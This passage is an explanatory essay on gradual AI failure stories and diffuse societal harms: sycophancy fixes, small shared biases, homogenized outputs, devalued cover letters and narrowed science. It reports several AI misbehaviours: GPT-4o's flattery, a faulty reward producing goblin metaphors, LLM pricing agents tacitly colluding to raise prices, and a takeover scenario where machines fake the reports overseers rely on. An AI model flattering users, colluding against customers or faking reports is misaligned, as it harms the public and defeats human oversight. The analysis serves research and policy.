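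Some of the corrections on a list may also not have worked. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, a former leader of OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown and whether the repair had worked. When a company announces a fix, outsiders learn that it changed something, but they need a separate test to find out whether the behaviour has gone.

Because of this selection effect, we can't use the fixes we hear about to estimate how many faults go uncorrected. But the effect doesn't show that many faults go unnoticed, since the list would look the same if none did. The list also leaves out the many problems that companies fix during development without telling anyone, which would count in favour of Barnett and colleagues.

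### How far should belief move?

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a size on this. It says how strongly a person should believe a claim after an observation, given how strongly they believed it before. The calculation is easiest with odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 0.20/0.80 = 0.25:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

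The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose someone gives a gradual failure story a 20% chance of being right. They think a company would quickly fix an obvious fault with probability 0.90 if the story is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. The two probabilities are close because even people who believe the story expect companies to fix what embarrasses them. After a quick fix, the odds that the story is right fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.90/0.95 = 0.237, a probability of about 19%.

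| Observation | Probability if the story is right | Probability if it is wrong | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious fault, quickly fixed | 0.90 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Ten such fixes, if independent | 0.35 | 0.60 | 13% |
| One obvious fault, not quickly fixed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 33% |
| A quiet, population-wide drift, found and reversed at its source | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8% |

The third row follows from the first because the probabilities of a quick fix and of no quick fix add up to one. Believers who count the lack of a quick fix as support for their story must therefore count a quick fix as evidence against it, though the evidence may be weak.

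The result depends heavily on the 0.90. Someone who takes gradual failure stories to mean that companies ignore even obvious faults might use 0.5 instead. The same fix would then lower their estimate from 20% to about 12%. People may therefore disagree about the GPT-4o rollback partly because they interpret the stories differently.

Ten fixes would lower the belief to about 13% if they were independent, with each giving new information, but they share most of their causes. A few companies make most of the widely used models, learn about faults from the same public complaints, and repair them with the same tools. After the first rollback, we know that this arrangement works for obvious, embarrassing faults, so we should expect the next fix to go well whichever view is right. If the probabilities of a successful fix under the two views rise to 0.99 and 0.995 after the first one, nine more fixes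 lower the belief only from 19.1% to 18.5%.

A run of good outcomes can be misleading. *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the *Titan*, a tourist submersible with sensors that measured the strain on its hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change. The operator, OceanGate, took the vessel on a few more deep dives, which went fine, but in June 2023 it imploded and killed everyone aboard. Repeated pressure had been pulling the layers of the hull apart. The successful dives were poor evidence that the hull was sound, because a weakening hull was also quite likely to survive them.

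The last row of the table describes a different sort of success. Suppose many AI models start to shift people's behaviour slightly in the same direction, and nobody could notice this in any single conversation. Researchers find the shift by studying the whole population, trace it to its cause, and get companies to remove that cause. This should surprise a believer in gradual failure, who expects such drifts to go unseen or to persist because somebody profits from them. A sceptic would expect it fairly often, though not always, since even a healthy society misses things. If the believer gives this outcome a probability of 0.2 and the sceptic gives it 0.6, one such case lowers belief in gradual failure from 20% to about 8%, a larger drop than ten independent rollbacks would produce.

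OpenAI has already dealt with a similar, though comic, problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A single mention was harmless, but the habit grew across model generations until it was hard to miss. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. Training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

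This was a small shift across a very large number of answers, and the company reversed it at its source. It should count for more than an ordinary rollback, but it was an easy case because a computer can count the word "goblin", users found it funny, and nobody was making money from it. Assuming this success had a probability of 0.7 if the gradual story is true and 0.8 otherwise, a 20% belief in that story falls to about 18%. A drift that customers enjoy and companies profit from, such as mild sycophancy, would be a harder test.

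### Could anything refute the story?

A sceptic may object that believers in gradual failure claim to be right when companies fail to fix their models, but say they expected success "for a while" when companies do fix them. Barnett and colleagues make a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that a theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to each new piece of evidence by saying that their theory was always compatible with it. Yudkowsky and Soares list ChatGPT's sycophantic update among their evidence that AI systems have alien motives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is distinctly human.

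Gradual failure stories are open to the same charge, but part of it is easy to answer. It is reasonable to predict both fixes and failures, just as a doctor may predict that a patient will probably improve for some months and then relapse. Counting the improvement and its absence as equally strong support for the prediction would be cheating, but stating probabilities in advance prevents this.

An observation can favor one view over another only if the two views lead us to expect different things. People who think patching will always be enough expect quick fixes today, and so does Christiano. Today's fixes therefore do little to show who is right, and the optimists' confidence about later, more powerful systems is no better tested than his pessimism. Christiano still bears more of the burden of proof, because he predicts that a pattern that has held so far will break. He gives a reason,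 that repair will become too hard for human reasoning, but he does not say when this will happen.

A version of the story that sets a time limit on "for a while" avoids the charge. Its defender might claim that over the next ten years, as AI takes on more work, people will discover faults later than they do now, depend more on AI systems to explain and repair them, and leave drifts in place when customers like them. If AI use grew over those ten years and the reverse happened, that version would be wrong. The 2019 essay describes a mechanism that could support such a claim, but it doesn't give dates.

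No evidence could count against a version of the story in which everything, including each fix, looks fine until it is too late. The last stage of Christiano's 2021 story is like this, since the reports show no trouble whether all is well or the machines have captured the sensors. But well before the machines can fake the reports, chief executives rely on AI for talking points about their own companies, and nobody can explain how the factories or the defences work. People could observe that loss of understanding as it happened. OpenAI's staff can still trace a flood of goblins to one reward signal, which suggests that the world is not yet near that stage.

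A claim that no observation could refute may still be true. But if someone holds the gradual failure story in a form so untestable that the GPT-4o rollback doesn't count against it, they can't cite the fault that led to the rollback as evidence for it.

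## How can a bias too small to see in one answer matter across millions?

People noticed the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o because it was obvious in a single screenshot. A much weaker bias would be hard to see in any one answer. It can still change what a whole population hears, because a bias shared by every answer doesn't cancel out over many answers the way random errors do.

### Adding up a small lean

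Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel, and researchers score how much each answer agrees with the user. The scores vary a lot, since some users were right and others weren't. Then a change in training makes every answer more agreeable by 0.05 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the distance of a typical score from the average. This is a shared shift, a small change in the same direction across many outputs that is too small to notice in any one of them. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any shift of this size.

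This lean is too small to notice by reading the answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who compared one answer from before the change with one from after, and guessed that the more agreeable one was newer, would be right 51.4% of the time.

Each score differs from the old average by *b* + *e*, where *b* = 0.05 is the lean and *e* is the effect of everything particular to that conversation. When researchers average *n* answers, *b* stays at 0.05, but the *e* terms mostly cancel, leaving a remainder with a typical size of 1/√*n*, the standard error. For 100 answers, the standard error is 0.1, twice the lean. For a million answers, it is 0.001, so the lean is 50 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

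Detecting the lean takes far fewer than a million answers. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, in a test that looks for a lean in either direction, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. They then need

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 answers

This assumes they already know the average score without the lean. If they have to estimate that average from a fresh sample of human replies, they need about 6,300 answers and the same number of replies.

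A person who asked ten questions a day would take about ten months to receive 3,100 answers, and would not be scoring them. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many almost at once, so it can easily find a bias of this size if it chooses to score answers for agreement. OpenAI's release tests did not do this before April 2025.

A difference of fifty standard errors proves that the lean exists, but not that it matters. The average user gets a barely different answer, and the change is easier to see at the extremes. Under a bell curve, 2.28% of the old answers were more than two standard deviations above the average, and 2.56% of the new ones are above that same line. Among a million people, about 2,800 more receive an extremely agreeable answer, a rise of 12%. If some of them then send a message they would otherwise have held back, the harm is real, although nobody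 can say which 2,800 they were. A lean also matters more when people's judgements are added up, as in a close vote, because individual errors cancel in the total while a shared lean remains.

The calculation assumes the scoring is unbiased. If the scoring program rated answers 0.05 too high on average, a model with no lean would still appear to lean by 50 standard errors, and collecting more answers would not reveal the mistake.

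### A baseline that moves

To measure the lean, researchers need to know how agreeable the answers would be without it. They can ask people what they would have told the user, but people who have used the model for a year may have become more agreeable themselves. If they have taken on a share *k* of the lean, the measured gap between model and people shrinks from 0.05 to (1 − *k*) × 0.05.

| Share of the lean that people have taken on | Gap left to measure | Answers needed to detect it |
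|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | about 3,100 |
| Half | 0.025 | about 12,500 |
| Nine tenths | 0.005 | about 314,000 |
| All | 0 | no number is enough |

The lean has had its greatest effect in the last row, where it has moved the whole population. But the gap between the model and human judgement is now zero, and a million answers only measure that zero very precisely. An auditor would correctly report that the two agree. Someone who watched the gap shrink over several years might think the company was fixing the model.

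Researchers can record people's judgements before a model's release as a baseline, but the baseline goes out of date. People's views change for many reasons besides AI, and nobody recorded an opinion in 2021 about a law passed in 2026. Researchers could also compare chatbot users with people who avoid chatbots, but the two groups probably differ in other ways, and people who avoid chatbots still talk to users and read what they write.

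In a cruder version of the problem, the human sample contains the model's own output. For a small pilot described in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) paid people online to answer three prompts. The researchers suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the answers as a human baseline.

### Have people's own words shifted?

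The clearest evidence of people becoming more like a model concerns vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people have started to talk like ChatGPT, and they later extended their data to April 2026. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models edit human texts and compared the word counts before and after. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list. They then looked for those words in 824,634 podcast episodes. They kept only episodes that sounded unscripted, because a person reading aloud might be reading something ChatGPT wrote.

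They dealt with the moving baseline by building what economists call a synthetic control. For each favoured word, they chose a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT does not favour, whose combined use had followed the same path as the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used the mix's later path to estimate how often people would have used the favoured word if ChatGPT had never appeared.

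In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It rose by about 31% in business podcasts and fell slightly in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no such rise.

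The rise of "delve" did not last. By the final six months of the data, people in science and technology podcasts were using it 15% less than the estimate. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word after the press made it famous as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their baselines. This is consistent with people correcting the shifts they notice and keeping the others, though a few words can't establish a general rule.

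The podcasts cannot show which speakers had used ChatGPT. A speaker might have picked up "delve" from a colleague or an article, and ChatGPT may also have influenced the comparison words a little. So the team ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use for each object, such as "mug" or "cup", choosing at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

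The experiment randomly assigned which word each person encountered, so only the chatbot can explain that difference. But it lasted a single session, and people copy words from human partners to a similar degree. The podcasts cover years of ordinary life, but it is harder to separate AI's influence from other causes in them. The link to ChatGPT's release date and the pattern across many words make a coincidence unlikely, at least for the first 18 months, when one company's model dominated. After that, people used a wider range of models, so it is harder to tell which one influenced them.

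The study shows that a model's habits can spread to people who don't notice, which a moving baseline requires. It doesn't show that AI has changed anyone's opinions, and a person who says "delve" is no worse off. Yakura and colleagues also suggest that new models trained on text shaped by older ones may produce less varied output. Researchers had expected original human language to limit this, but that language is no longer independent of the models.

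### Good answers that are nearly the same

When answers all shift in the same direction, their average moves. They can also become more alike while their average stays the same, which is another form of correlation. Each person may get a good answer, but thousands of people get nearly the same one.

This matters because groups gain accuracy from members who make different mistakes. If 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. If all 101 instead follow the same model, which is right 90% of the time, each adviser improves, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because the advisers now all fail on the same questions. This reliance on a single system is usually called *algorithmic monoculture*. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites a proof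 by Kleinberg and Raghavan that decision-makers who converge on one algorithm can decide worse as a group even when the algorithm is more accurate than each of them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that such correlated errors also occur in practice.

Consulting several models would help if the models differed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a social media page's motto. They had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how closely the lists matched. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction.

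In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both described a range of phone cases with the phrase "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. If these results are right, users who switch companies gain less variety than they might expect, and a company that restores an older model does not bring variety back.

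Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are similar but argue that comparing them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, makes the effect look larger than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. Among such pairs with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Answers therefore still pass that threshold two to three times as often as different ideas alone would explain, but this effect is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure for unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

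Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and found two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues put a similar request to 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the rest used many rarer images. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so without a set of human answers, nobody can tell whether 80% is unusually narrow or typical of what people write. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

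Other studies do compare models' answers with people's, although on narrower tasks. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by 10 models with stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett, who gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI systems produced less varied product ideas than people in all 32 of its comparisons. Together these results make it fairly safe to say that models vary less than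 people on creative tasks. The size of the difference is much less certain, ranging from small to enormous in the last study.

Users may be able to recover some of the variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for instance by asking for a metaphor most models would not choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers became impossible to classify. D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, added little variety to stories.

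### Writing with the same assistant

Most people don't publish a chatbot's answer as it stands, so what they do with it matters too. In the best-known experiment on this, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

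Readers preferred the stories written with AI help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings (roughly, how publishable a story seemed) by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most. But the stories in the two AI groups were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, their similarity to the rest of their group was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five, from a baseline of about 90.

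People often quote these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, but those figures are shares of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group that worked alone. As a proportion of the original similarity, the rise is about 1%. Standard deviations give a better sense of the size than either kind of percentage, and the published standard errors imply a shift of roughly half a standard deviation, about ten times the lean in the quarrels example. Even so, someone reading only one story would just see a slightly better story.

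Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that the writers had converged because GPT-4 gave all of them similar ideas. They ran the original prompt 30 times and got plots that closely resembled one another. They then invented ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes, had a model write plots as each character would, and offered writers a random selection. The 97 stories they collected showed no significant increase in similarity, and in one analysis, stories by writers who could see a single plot were more varied than stories by those who worked alone. The experiment was small and had only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, but it supports the plausible explanation that people converge because they start from the same suggestion.

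How similar AI-assisted writing becomes also depends on what people want from it. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people work freely with a chatbot on a short story (200 participants) or an advert for a camera (400), and paid bonuses either for technical quality or for standing out. The chatbot's full drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People edited these drafts heavily, which restored much of the variety. Those paid to stand out copied less and differed more from one another, although this was statistically significant only for the adverts, and they still varied less than people who wrote alone. Participants with more experience of AI relied on its suggestions more and produced more uniform work. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) adds that a chatbot that asks questions can broaden people's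 ideas, while one that offers suggestions sometimes narrows them.

Summaries of the wider literature also find that AI makes people's work more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results from 1,017 participants and found that variety fell by 0.86 standard deviations when people worked with AI, though the confidence interval was wide (0.40 to 1.33). Dolan reports that a larger analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, covering 19 studies, found the same effect, most strongly when people were generating ideas for a specific problem. The effect was small but still present in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory. Only a few studies had tested whether it carried over into later tasks done without AI, but there were early signs that it did. If so, people's unaided work is a shifting baseline too.

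### When a shared shift is harmless or good

A small shift shared across millions of answers can help as well as harm. Suppose a training change makes every answer 0.05 standard deviations more accurate. No user would notice, but if accuracy follows a bell curve, about 2,600 fewer people in a million would receive an answer more than two standard deviations below the old average. Companies make many such small improvements, and anyone who worries about invisible harm across millions of answers should also count the invisible benefits.

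We also want everyone to get the same answer when a question has only one right answer. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 35,000 real requests and judged that around a quarter were of this kind. If a thousand people ask how many milligrams of a medicine a child can safely take, they should all get the same number. The danger is that they all get the same wrong number, because no user could discover the mistake by comparing answers with a neighbour.

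A shift in the human baseline may even be a good sign. When people learn something true from a model, their judgements move towards its answers, just as they do when people pick up a bias from it. Comparing models with people therefore cannot separate learning from drift. For factual questions, researchers can check both against something independent of them, such as a later measurement or a published record. Advice about a quarrel has no correct answer to check against, so the nearest substitute may be to follow up a year later and see whether the two people are still in contact.

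## How can answers that help each user leave everyone worse off?

A shared shift involves a small fault in every answer. But answers with no fault can also leave society worse off, because an answer that helps the person who asked for it can harm somebody else. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. For example, a steelworks can make good, cheap steel and pollute a river. Inspecting the steel wouldn't reveal the pollution, and checking a chatbot's answers for accuracy, honesty and usefulness won't reveal harm to people outside the conversation.

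### When a good letter stops meaning anything

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains why employers read cover letters. A letter that deals with the details of a job takes effort to write, but less for someone who understands the work. Able applicants therefore write specific letters, and weak ones mostly don't. This helps the employer learn who is able, even if the job involves no writing.

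Suppose Ana and Ben both apply to build a small website for an employer who has never met either of them. Ana's work would be worth $200 to the employer and Ben's would be worth $120 (both figures are invented). Ana writes a letter specific to the job in ten minutes. Ben would need an evening to work out what the job involves before he could write one as good. That isn't worth it for a job this small, so he sends the letter he sends to everyone.

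| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Price asked | $130 | $100 |
| Value of the work | $200 | $120 |
| Gain the employer expects when only Ana's letter is good | $70 | $20 |
| Gain the employer expects when both letters are good | $30 | $60 |

The employer hires Ana. Now suppose that both applicants have a chatbot that can read the job post and write a specific letter in seconds. The employer can't tell the applicants apart, so it values each at the average of $160 and hires Ben because he is cheaper. It expects to gain $60 but gains only $20. Ana has lost the job, and the employer is $50 worse off than before. This can happen even if everything in Ben's letter is true, and an auditor who read the letter would probably call it excellent.

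In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade most of the applications on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post. An application got no marks for being specific if the freelancer had copied its letter almost word for word from an earlier one.

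Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising an application's score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the last four months of the data, the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and an application's score no longer predicted how the job turned out. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the ones that took longest scored worse.

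AI-assisted stories became more alike, but the applications' scores were more spread out than before. Even so, employers could no longer learn much from the differences.

To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the letters from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Average wages fell by 5%, and freelancers' total gains from the market fell by 4%. Employers gained very slightly, because they paid less for the worse work. In the example of Ana and Ben, the price also falls, but not by enough to make up for the difference in quality.

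The loss across everyone in the market was 1%. The able freelancers lost much more, and some of what they lost went to weaker rivals and employers. The simulation also assumes that letters become completely useless, but real employers still gave them some weight in 2024.

### The cost to people who wrote their own letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around 19 April 2023, when it gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter based on the job post. Across 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing work, they measured how closely the keywords in each letter matched those in the post. Using the tool raised this match by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. Freelancers submitted over three quarters of the AI-written letters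 within a minute of pressing the button.

After the tool launched, the link between a closely matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, perhaps only because employers could recognise them. But it also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, so someone who still wrote careful letters by hand got about a third less benefit from them because of what other applicants were doing. Some of these letters were probably written with ChatGPT instead, so it is uncertain how much people who used no AI lost.

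When deciding whom to contact, employers soon gave 22% more weight to a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted the letters more than newcomers did. Cui and colleagues found no change in how often employers interviewed or hired someone, how often freelancers completed the work, or what freelancers earned, but the study covered only about five months.

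These steady totals are reassuring, but they could stay steady even if able newcomers were losing jobs to less able people with more reviews. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest this could happen. Apart from the letter and the price, what employers could see about a freelancer, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Reputation is therefore a poor replacement for the letter, and someone applying for a first job has none. Cui and colleagues warn that school-leavers and college applicants may be worse off than freelancers for this reason.

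Changing one model would do little to restore the old signal. Withdrawing the website's tool might help a little, since employers' interest in good letters fell further after it launched. But that interest had begun to fall when ChatGPT came out, and applicants could go back to ChatGPT or one of its rivals. Improving the model would probably make matters worse, because a better chatbot writes a more convincing letter for a weak applicant. Galdin and Silbert suggest remedies for employers and websites, which could use tests that AI can't game, or hire people for short trials and judge the work itself.

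### Polished papers

Readers of scientific papers have relied on a similar signal. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before other experts have reviewed them. The study identified probable AI assistance from the wording of their abstracts. Once researchers began using AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who had not, depending on the archive.

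Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

Reviewers didn't accept more of these papers, as they would have if complex prose had fooled them, so peer review was still working to some extent. But reviewing takes more time, because reviewers have more papers to read and can no longer use the writing as a rough guide to the care behind each one. The study can't show that AI caused the reversal, since researchers with weak results may have been more likely to use it. It also misses AI-assisted papers whose authors edited the text heavily.

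The old signal was unfair to people who did good research but found English difficult. Output rose most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can't rely on the writing will turn to an author's reputation and university instead, which would take away some of what these researchers have gained. They also suggest that AI programs could check the methods and claims. Fixing one model would not help an editor, because the papers they receive are written with many different models.

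### More papers on fewer topics

AI can also make each scientist more productive while drawing scientists towards the same problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers whose research used AI, mostly older machine learning methods rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

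Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by mapping each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for the others, and the difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that built on the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that many groups were working on the same question separately.

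The main reason seems to be that AI works best where data is plentiful, so scientists who use AI gather in those areas. A topic's popularity and its priority for funders made almost no difference.

This can be sensible for each scientist and still leave a gap. Suppose two teams can each work on a popular problem with plenty of data or a neglected one with little. The two solutions would be equally valuable, and if both teams solve the same problem, they share the credit. Without AI, a team has a 35% chance of solving the popular problem and a 30% chance of solving the neglected one. If one team has taken the popular problem, the other can expect 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.35²/2 = 0.29 of a solution's credit by working on the same problem and 0.30 by taking the neglected one. The teams therefore choose different problems and together solve 0.65 problems on average.

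Suppose AI raises the chance on the popular problem to 60% but can't help with the other. Joining the popular problem is now worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6²/2 = 0.42, so both teams work on it, and the neglected problem has no chance of being solved. On average they solve 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 problems, which is more than they solved without AI but less than the 0.90 they would have solved if one team had stayed with the neglected problem.

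The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a decline in the range of science over time. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have changed the overall range much. Adding narrow papers also doesn't remove the topics that other papers cover. The range shrinks only if AI draws people away from topics they would otherwise have studied, and this comparison can't show whether it does.

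Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers cited a somewhat broader range of work after they started writing with language models. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer and less famous work. Both findings may be right, because a scientist can read more widely and still choose a problem with plenty of data.

No single model caused the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe, since their data include decades of different methods. Funders could counteract it by paying people to collect data on neglected questions. But Hao and colleagues worry that policy may be moving in the opposite direction, with calls for more support for research that uses AI. Scientists can return to a neglected topic later, but this is harder if the people who understood it have retired.

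### High prices without an agreement

In hiring and science, the harm comes from many people using AI separately. Harm can also come from AI systems responding to one another. Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each uses a program to set its price every week. The table gives invented figures for one shop's weekly profit, in thousands of dollars.

| | Rival keeps its price high | Rival cuts its price |
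|---|---|---|
| Keep the price high | 6 | 2 |
| Cut the price | 9 | 4 |

If the shops competed for only one week, each would do better by cutting its price, whatever the other did. Both would cut, they would earn 4 each, and customers would pay less. But the shops compete every week and can see each other's prices. A shop that cuts its price earns 9 in the first week, then 4 a week once its rival does the same. After three weeks it has made 17, compared with 18 if both had kept their prices high. A program that maximizes long-term profit and predicts that its rival will match a price cut will therefore keep its price high.

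Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that a simple learning algorithm, which tries out prices and remembers which ones are profitable, could learn without help to set prices above the competitive level. Sceptics doubted that real businesses would use it, because it needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit it.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put one in charge of each of two competing firms. Each model saw all the prices from earlier rounds and its own sales. The researchers told it in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation, punishing a rival, or that the rival was a computer. The models could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly and consistently settled above the competitive level.

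Small differences in the instructions changed the result. When the researchers repeated that the goal was long-term profit, profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have made. When they mentioned instead that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The models often mentioned the danger of a price war in their written reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports related behaviour in a simulation where firms choose quantities of several products, and the models divided the market between them.

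Any one of these prices is hard to call a fault in the model, because the firm asked for profit and got it. Human managers also keep prices high. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that managers with greater cognitive skills prefer to keep prices high and get into fewer price wars. Customers pay the higher prices, and they are not part of the conversation between the firm and its model. An inspector who saw one price couldn't detect the problem without knowing what the price would have been under real competition. Researchers can calculate that competitive price in a simulation, but they have to estimate it in a real market.

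Fish and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the model with a newer one, GPT-5.2, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing program. A program that always undercut its rival would presumably bring prices down, even if only one firm used it. But in the example of the two shops, that firm would earn 4 a week instead of 6, so it has no reason to install one.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2024) among the empirical studies supporting the concern. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could mean that competition had weakened or that the software was better at working out what customers would pay. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but an airline may face many competitors,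 whereas the main experiment had only two firms.

In response, several regulators are developing guidelines for pricing algorithms, and Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Regulating the instructions given to the models would be difficult, since phrases that seem harmless can raise prices. Researchers are also looking for ways to prevent the behaviour in the models, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

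### A bias that appears only in a group

Pricing programs at least have an owner who benefits from the outcome, but a group of models can also reach a result that nobody asked for. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. In each round, two copies picked a letter from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of only its last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. Even so, the whole group soon settled on one letter.

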